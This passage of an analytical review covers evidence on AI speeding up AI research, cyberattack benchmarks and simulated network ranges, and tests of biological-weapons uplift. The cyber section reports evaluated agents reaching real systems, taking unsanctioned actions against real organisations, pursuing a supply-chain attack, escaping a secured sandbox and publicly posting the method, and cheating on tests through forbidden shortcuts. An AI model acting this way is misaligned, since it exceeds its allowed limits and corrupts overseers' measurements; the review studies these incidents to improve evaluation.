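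The rate varies widely with the type of work. OpenAI reports 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore raise the average even if the agents did not improve. If 20% of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing such code, the overall rate would be 36%. If monitoring rose to 60%, it would be 57%. OpenAI acknowledges that such a change may explain part of the rise. The average could also understate improvement, because researchers may give harder tasks to agents they have learned to trust. Reporting the trend separately for each type of work would largely solve the problem.

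OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) explains that this is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October is lower than that description might suggest because it measures work done without human help. At the time of the announcement, people still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

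Agent use has grown even faster than success. By October, the median researcher's daily agent use would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's public prices, up 62% in a month. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. These figures show how much computation researchers use, but they don't measure how much of the agents' work is useful.

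OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. A team willing to give up 40% of its staff believes the remaining 60% could do as much with agents as the whole team could without them. If output is proportional to team size, this implies that agents multiply output by about 1.7. If output grows only with the square root of team size, because people get in each other's way, the factor is 1.3. These answers are guesses, since nobody had to make the trade, but it is easier to imagine losing colleagues than to estimate how many times more productive agents make you.

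### How METR measured progress at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster than before. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team worked from 12 August to 29 October with Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, internal surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees.

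METR estimated that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR judges overall that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its researchers also warn that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards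 look like an acceleration.

The index also relies on tasks that are easy to check, so its pace could double while the models' judgement improved much more slowly. And a one-point gain may represent more progress in one part of the scale than in another, as Gregory Lewis argues about capability scales in general. METR concluded that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at the earlier pace. This is accurate for the index, but less certain for what the models can do.

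### Whether AI caused the acceleration

Faster progress could have many causes, such as more computing power, more staff or a few good ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

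METR believes that AI's share of the acceleration has grown over time and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. This fits with staff telling the team that AI helps mainly as an assistant and rarely makes important contributions by itself. But the measured acceleration begins in October 2025, when other causes mattered more. A pace that rose as AI use increased would be much better evidence that AI was the cause, but one average for the year cannot show whether that happened.

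Other explanations are possible. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the increase. This is consistent with METR's finding about training computation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Catching up would also explain the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models.

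*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, puts the pace on OpenAI's internal version of the index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If AI assistance had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, one might expect a larger effect at OpenAI, whose researchers also use agents heavily. The two periods overlap, which hides part of any acceleration, and OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer. Still, this rough comparison is a reason to doubt that every leading company has doubled its pace.

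### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration rests largely on evidence that Anthropic removed from the published report. METR had agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on the missing material. METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled the question.

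ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, particularly if the details are about training methods. It is a weaker reason to withhold evidence about the size of the speed-up. A second group of outside researchers could review the rest without publishing it.

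Even before METR's assessment, Anthropic described how much AI was speeding up its research differently in public and in private. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already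 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What researchers report and what experiments find

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than the index shows. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The estimates came from informal polls on the company's Slack, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. They could be accurate and still fit the index, because staff may be thinking mainly of the tasks that AI helps with. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast, the formula at the start of this section gives an overall speedup of only about 1.8 times.

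Earlier claims of this kind met similar doubts. After Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined what the figure meant. It could mean that the model helps the company as much as if every technical employee worked four times as many hours. People who report that they code four times faster may mean something weaker. METR (2026) had also criticised an Anthropic staff survey used in a February risk report for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions.

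Records of output avoid some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. This is Kwa's personal opinion, and others at METR disagree. One common model calculates the gain in research output by raising the increase in code to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third, eight times as much code doubles research output. But if AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and research output grows by a factor of about 1.6.

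Experiments measure the effect better because they assign AI use at random. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether to allow AI tools on each task. AI increased the time they took by 19%, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces these results.

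Results varied widely around the average. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant gives his own result as anything from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speed-up. He suggests that he lost time because he would look at something else while a prompt was running and keep looking long after the answer had arrived. He bases this explanation mostly on his work outside the trial, as he was more careful during the trial.

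Programmers in that trial used early-2025 tools, mainly based on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current models. In newer data that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. These estimates probably understate the time saved, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks from the study that they did not want to do without AI. AI is likely to help most on those tasks.

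Timing one task at a time also doesn't match how researchers now work. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once, so a task could take longer even while the researcher completes more work in a day. A better trial would give whole teams access to different agents for several weeks and compare how much useful research they produced. METR thinks a controlled comparison of the same researchers with and without AI would be extremely informative but hard to organise. The older trial is still good evidence that people can misjudge whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

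### Naam's objection

Naam thinks benchmarks badly mislead forecasters about real AI research. As the previous section described, he finds that 80% time horizons are minutes for real tasks at Google and OpenAI, compared with hours in estimates based on benchmarks. He says the original AI 2027 scenario, an influential forecast of rapid self-improvement, overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. He also thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

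Unclear instructions and broken tools could explain some of these failures. Naam adjusts for these problems, but nobody knows exactly how common they are. If one task in ten was impossible as given, the 80% horizon for the remaining tasks would be about 60% longer, based on a rough curve through OpenAI's October success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks. It would still be far below the benchmark estimates. The difference in whose working time is measured, described in the previous section, narrows the gap more but does not close it.

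Even a large gap would not rule out a substantial speed-up, because a researcher can benefit from an agent that fails more than half the time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. The researcher works on something else while the agent runs, and does the task alone if the attempt fails. At the March success rate of 23%, the researcher spends an average of 2.8 hours per task, a speed-up of 7%. At the October rate of 46%, the average is 2.1 hours, a speed-up of 42%. The speed-up would be smaller if mistakes were hard to spot, and larger if researchers could tell in advance which tasks the agent would complete successfully.

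Naam's figures are therefore strong evidence against the claim that agents can reliably do days of AI research alone. They are much weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, in which most of the acceleration comes from people working with AI. Naam rightly complains that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI and Google, has not published success rates by task length. If Anthropic's agents are no more successful than OpenAI's, it is harder to believe that they have nearly doubled the company's pace.

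## Testing the ability to attack computer systems

Success is easier to define for a cyberattack than for AI research, because an attacker either obtains the protected data or doesn't. The tests range from written questions to simulations of a whole company network. Models have passed some of the more realistic tests within months, although testers expected those to stay difficult longer than the others.

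### Questions and hacking competitions

The simplest tests ask questions about computer security and compare the replies with an answer key. They are cheap to run, but a model may answer these questions correctly without being able to break into a system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, began with chat-based probing in 2023 and has since moved to practical exercises, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

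In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must find a weakness in a prepared target and use it to retrieve a secret string, the flag. A program checks the flag, so grading is simple. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such exercises from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Its human baseline is the time the first team took to solve each exercise in competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. An ordinary professional would probably need longer.

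In August 2024 the best of eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of Cybench's 40 exercises (17.5%). Without hints, no model solved an exercise that had taken the first team to solve it more than 11 minutes. The harness allowed only 15 actions per exercise, so better elicitation might have raised these scores. By April 2026, about 20 months later, Claude Mythos Preview could solve every exercise in a subset of 35 on all ten attempts. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about the best models.

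Memory may have contributed to the perfect score, because the competitions' organisers had published detailed solutions long before Mythos Preview appeared. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on a university competition's 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which took place after the model's training data ended. But AISI's own exercises also show rapid progress. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

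### Known flaws in real software

Other benchmarks use flaws that people have already found and repaired in real programs. CyberGym, released in 2025, has 1,507 such flaws. The model gets a description of a flaw and must write an input that crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview scored 83%.

That 83% may be close to the highest achievable score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't say clearly that the model must use the flaw described, so a model that crashes the program through a different flaw gets no credit. Without that restriction, the best models cause a crash more than 95% of the time. Epoch AI therefore suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, about a year after its release.

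Crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and awards points for each of 16 increasing degrees of control. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and gives credit only if the model can run code of its choice. Its builders estimate that this is possible for 60% to 70% of the flaws, so a perfect model would score about 65%. Epoch AI considered both benchmarks unsaturated in June 2026. Its summaries list no human baseline for either, so the scores can only be used to compare models with each other. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, used ExploitBench this way and found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models.

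Even when a test includes many attempts, the successes can depend on only a few flaws. Anthropic ran 250 attempts to exploit flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, starting from 50 groups of crashes. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, whichever group the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than older models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than before. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two flaws as promising and wasted its effort on them.

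All these tests supply the flaw or a crash that points to it, while a real attacker often has to find the flaw first. Epoch AI knows of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so the evidence has to come from real software. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. Many of them had been using Mythos Preview to check their code, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work. Spending more on a search should find more flaws even with an older model. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

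### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

A real attack usually combines many steps, and a model that can do each one separately may still fail to put them in order or recover from its own mistakes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* gives this as a reason to test whole scenarios. Irregular also says that single-task tests underestimate the risk, but they seem more likely to overestimate it, because they miss these failures and so make the model look more capable than it is.

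AISI built a simulated company network, or *range*, called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The goal is to steal data from a protected database, and the steps form nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. This estimate is a judgement about the whole task, so it is a weaker human baseline than a timed attempt.

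In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. In the other seven attempts, Mythos Preview averaged about 18 steps, just over half of the attack.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports results for that version and for GPT-5.5. The results also cover a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site and had not been completed by any model before.

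| Model | Range | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals assume that a model's attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The first two overlap a great deal, so ten attempts each are too few to establish that the newer version is better at The Last Ones. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. At the success rates AISI observed, it would have needed about 20 attempts per version for a statistically significant difference. The newer version also did better on Cooling Tower, so it probably is better, but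 the size of the improvement is unclear.

These success rates also depend on the limit on *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write. AISI allowed up to 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. Developers may also count attempts differently. OpenAI counts one of its ranges as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so a model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass more than 99% of the time.

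### A network with no planted route

AISI's harder range is Zero Energy. Unlike with The Last Ones, its builders did not put a route through it, and they included many of the protections a careful company would use. AISI spent five months developing it with help from the security company SpecterOps. A model completes it by obtaining one administrator's credential in the research part of the network.

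AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by a technical fault. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates start at 74% and 72%, so both models are reliable on this cyber range.

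Time and cost still distinguish the two models, though completion rates don't. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

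The range was easier than AISI had intended. A configuration mistake let the models connect to internal systems that they should have had to reach by breaking into others first. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same advantages, and if so, they alone can't explain why the newer models succeeded. But because of these advantages, the result is weak evidence of how well a model could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

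### How fast the exercises are getting longer

AISI also estimates time horizons like METR's, but for cyber exercises and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would make the horizon 2.8 times as long and the second 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

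The February estimate doesn't depend much on any single model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The horizons of the newest models are much less certain. Only six exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its exercises and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Few of the timed attempts were at the longest exercises.

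These results come from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens per exercise, a fortieth of the limit for the ranges. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Keeping the limit fixed makes old and new models comparable, but probably makes progress look slower than it is, because recent models gain more from extra tokens.

### From a simulation to a real attack

The most serious weakness of these tests is that nobody tries to stop the attack. AISI acknowledges that its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated protection, but no person or AI system responds to an alert. Active defenders could make a great difference in a long attack. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 5% chance that a defender would notice and stop the intruder, only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would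 finish, and a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, does not treat the Zero Energy result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, points out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Many organisations have old systems and no team monitoring them at night, so the result is more worrying for them than for a bank with a large security department.

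Hints make a test easier in a different way. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of hints on Cybench by leading models through each exercise with a series of smaller questions. With three attempts and one of the better harnesses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 20% to 27.5%. The hardest exercise it solved with the questions had taken the first human team just over two hours, compared with 11 minutes for the hardest it solved without them. The questions did not help it in the standard harness with one attempt. A planted route is a subtler hint because it guarantees that a way in exists. This is one reason Zero Energy is a better test than The Last Ones.

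Testers also switch off a model's safeguards, so their results show what the model can do rather than what a member of the public could make it do. This is the right choice for models with downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. It could widen again if open models are slow to match closed models' recent jumps in performance.

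Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret. AISI found that all five models it checked sometimes used shortcuts or forbidden actions, in 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview and up to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Finding an unexpected way into a system can show skill, and a real attacker would use it. But if the model gets the flag by exploiting a fault in the test software, its success is weak evidence that it could attack other targets. Testers therefore need to review what the agent did before deciding how to score the run.

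None of these tests measures how much a model would help a human attacker. AISI did not study this in the Zero Energy report, but it notes that a person steering the agent could improve the results. A model that fails to complete a range alone could still be useful to a criminal who can get it past the step where it gets stuck.

### When a test reaches real systems

In a cyber test, evaluators switch off a capable model's safeguards, instruct it to break into computers and let it work for hours. If the test environment isn't fully isolated, the model may continue its attack outside it. In 2026, agents under evaluation at several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reached real systems. During a routine AISI cyber test, agents also took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October, AISI published an investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had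 pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software or services that other people rely on.

These incidents are evidence that models can use their skills against real systems. They are a poor basis for estimating a success rate, because outsiders don't know how many targets the agents tried, and failed attempts are less likely to become known. They also raise the question of whether an agent will stay within the limits of its task, which a capability score doesn't measure. AISI has since tested this in a simulation and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

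The isolation generally failed because some route to the outside remained open, either by mistake or because the testers needed a connection and thought it was restricted enough. Anthropic described an early example in its April report on Mythos Preview. During a behavioural test, a simulated user asked an earlier version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The computer could supposedly reach only a few approved services, but the model used it to gain broad internet access. It sent the message and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. In a separate external test, Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured and updated environment, so careful isolation did help.

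Isolation is hard to guarantee, as AISI's mistake in Zero Energy shows. That mistake let the models start deeper inside the simulation, but a similar mistake at the simulation's outer edge could have let them out. AISI ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet switched off. It has also changed the security of its test environment, though it says work remains. It released a tool, Transect, that helps testers follow what an agent did during a long run. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cyber evaluations.

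An agent tested without internet access can't look up documentation or download tools, so it may do worse in the test than it would for a real attacker, who has no reason to disconnect it. Testers can copy useful documents and tools into the environment beforehand, but they have to guess what the agent will need.

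## Testing help with biological weapons

Testers of hacking ability can let a model attack a copy of a company network, but biology has no equivalent, because testing a finished weapon would mean making one. Even producing parts of a weapon to demonstrate that AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A Microsoft team designed modified DNA sequences to show that they could evade the safety checks of companies that sell DNA, but did not make any to see if they worked, after being warned that this might look like weapons development.

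Evaluators instead write a threat model, break it into stages, and test harmless skills that resemble the dangerous ones.

### An attack in stages

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the stages of developing a biological weapon. The attacker starts with an idea, obtains a design, then repeatedly builds, tests and redesigns the agent until it is ready for release. An AI model may help a great deal at one stage and very little at another.

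Suppose an attempt has four stages, with chances of success of 50%, 50%, 10% and 10%. The whole attempt then succeeds 0.25% of the time. A model that made the first two stages certain would raise this to 1%. A model that raised just one of the hard stages from 10% to 50% would raise it to 1.25%. A test that covers only the easy stages can therefore miss the most important kind of help.

The threat model also has to specify who the attacker is. A novice needs help at almost every stage, while a trained biologist may need it at only one, so a model that is useless to a novice could still be dangerous in the hands of a trained biologist. Li and colleagues also distinguish between AI that gives more people access to existing threats and AI that makes new ones possible.

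Evaluators need safe topics to ask about for each stage. Li and colleagues ask about knowledge that an attacker would need before reaching the dangerous part, knowledge closely related to that part, or knowledge of a single component. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer tasks for AI agents, adds that a program should check the agent's work where possible and that each task needs a precisely described human baseline.

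### Multiple-choice questions

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on biology, computer security and chemistry. About 1,270 are on biology, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the builders removed sensitive material before publishing the set. Researchers also use it to test *unlearning*, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping its other abilities.

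A model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. Li and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't show that a model can help, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working series of steps. They also say that most of the material on the building stage is easy to find online. A model that knows this material therefore gives an attacker little extra help.

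### Troubleshooting in the laboratory

Biological experiments often fail, and working out why takes experience. SecureBio, a non-profit, built the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure this skill. Hindustan Times reports that three dozen leading virologists took parts of the test and scored 22% on average. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). By spring 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

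The experts' score of 22% is low partly because the scoring is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones. With five statements per question, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, would score 22%, and someone who is right 90% of the time would score 59%. The models therefore still outperform the experts, but the gap in accuracy on individual statements is smaller than the gap in scores. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues for help.

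LAB-Bench (2024) uses multiple-choice questions about ordinary biology research. The best models often beat experts on it too, though not on every part. On ProtocolQA, which asks about laboratory procedures, OpenAI reported 43.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026, compared with 54% for experts. The successor, *LABBench2* (2026), asks for open-ended answers and requires models to find sources or read files. Models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original, so the simpler format probably raised their earlier scores.

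Choosing the next experiment seems to be harder for models than answering questions about one. In *LabBench*, an unrelated test with a similar name, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Results with short hints suggested that the agents had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it. However, the criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose points for an equally sensible alternative. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another such test, with 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data.

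### Whether the question sets are saturated

Companies used to rely on biology benchmarks to help rule out risk, because a model that scored below experts was unlikely to replace one. In a METR article, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial described below argues that this no longer works. Models now outperform experts on most of these benchmarks and often beat new ones within months.

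The article calls many AI benchmarks saturated, but VCT does not fit the definition used so far, because scores of 55% to 61% are well below the maximum. With 322 questions, the six-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors, which is too small to rank those models reliably. The scores look more like stagnation, unless faulty questions put the ceiling near 60%. The argument holds either way, because it depends on whether models beat the experts, not on how close they are to the maximum.

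### Probing by experts

Experts can find mistakes that no answer key anticipated. Anthropic asked biologists to use its Mythos model to plan a catastrophic attack, and evaluators judged the results. According to Hindustan Times, even the best plans were flawed, and one evaluator said that some of the model's suggestions would guarantee failure. PhD-level experts also wrote better laboratory procedures, much faster, with Anthropic's models than with the internet alone, but every procedure contained a critical error. When an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model's replies often encouraged it.

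This kind of probing is more informative than a single score, but it depends on a few people's judgement, and another panel might be more or less strict. Nobody carries out the plans, so the evaluators can only predict that a mistake would make a plan fail. A skilled person might notice the mistake during the work and correct it.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift by giving biology novices problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. They scored 28% on VCT.

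The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The study was also small, with only ten people doing the written and multiple-choice tasks and switching between the two conditions. Some participants had experience in testing models or writing prompts. Reporting the gain as a ratio can also make it hard to judge, since a rise from 5% to 21% and one from 20% to 83% are both roughly fourfold.

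*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict how well someone completes a whole laboratory procedure.

### A trial in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, while the other 76 people had only the internet.

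The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

Four people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The result surprised most of the people whose predictions Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

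| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

### What the trial could have detected

A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than they saw, so the trial had little power. They calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. With a conventional two-sided test, the rate would have had to reach about 22% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

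The result is good evidence against the large effect the researchers designed the trial to detect, but weak evidence against a smaller one. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI models could have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

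Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a small harm as well as a substantial benefit, but the estimated probability of some benefit is about 85%. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, it would make completing all three about 2.9 times as likely. The model's estimate for the whole core sequence is only 1.32, so there is no sign that the gains compounded in this way.

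Other results suggested modest help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance in a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

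The trial may have understated how useful AI would be to a real attacker, who could work for longer than eight weeks and study between sessions. Participants may also have needed more practice with the models, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. But the people who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project.

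### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Some people took the result as evidence that hands-on skill is the main barrier. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, with an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at one part of the DNA task, choosing the right materials, which people could do entirely at a computer.

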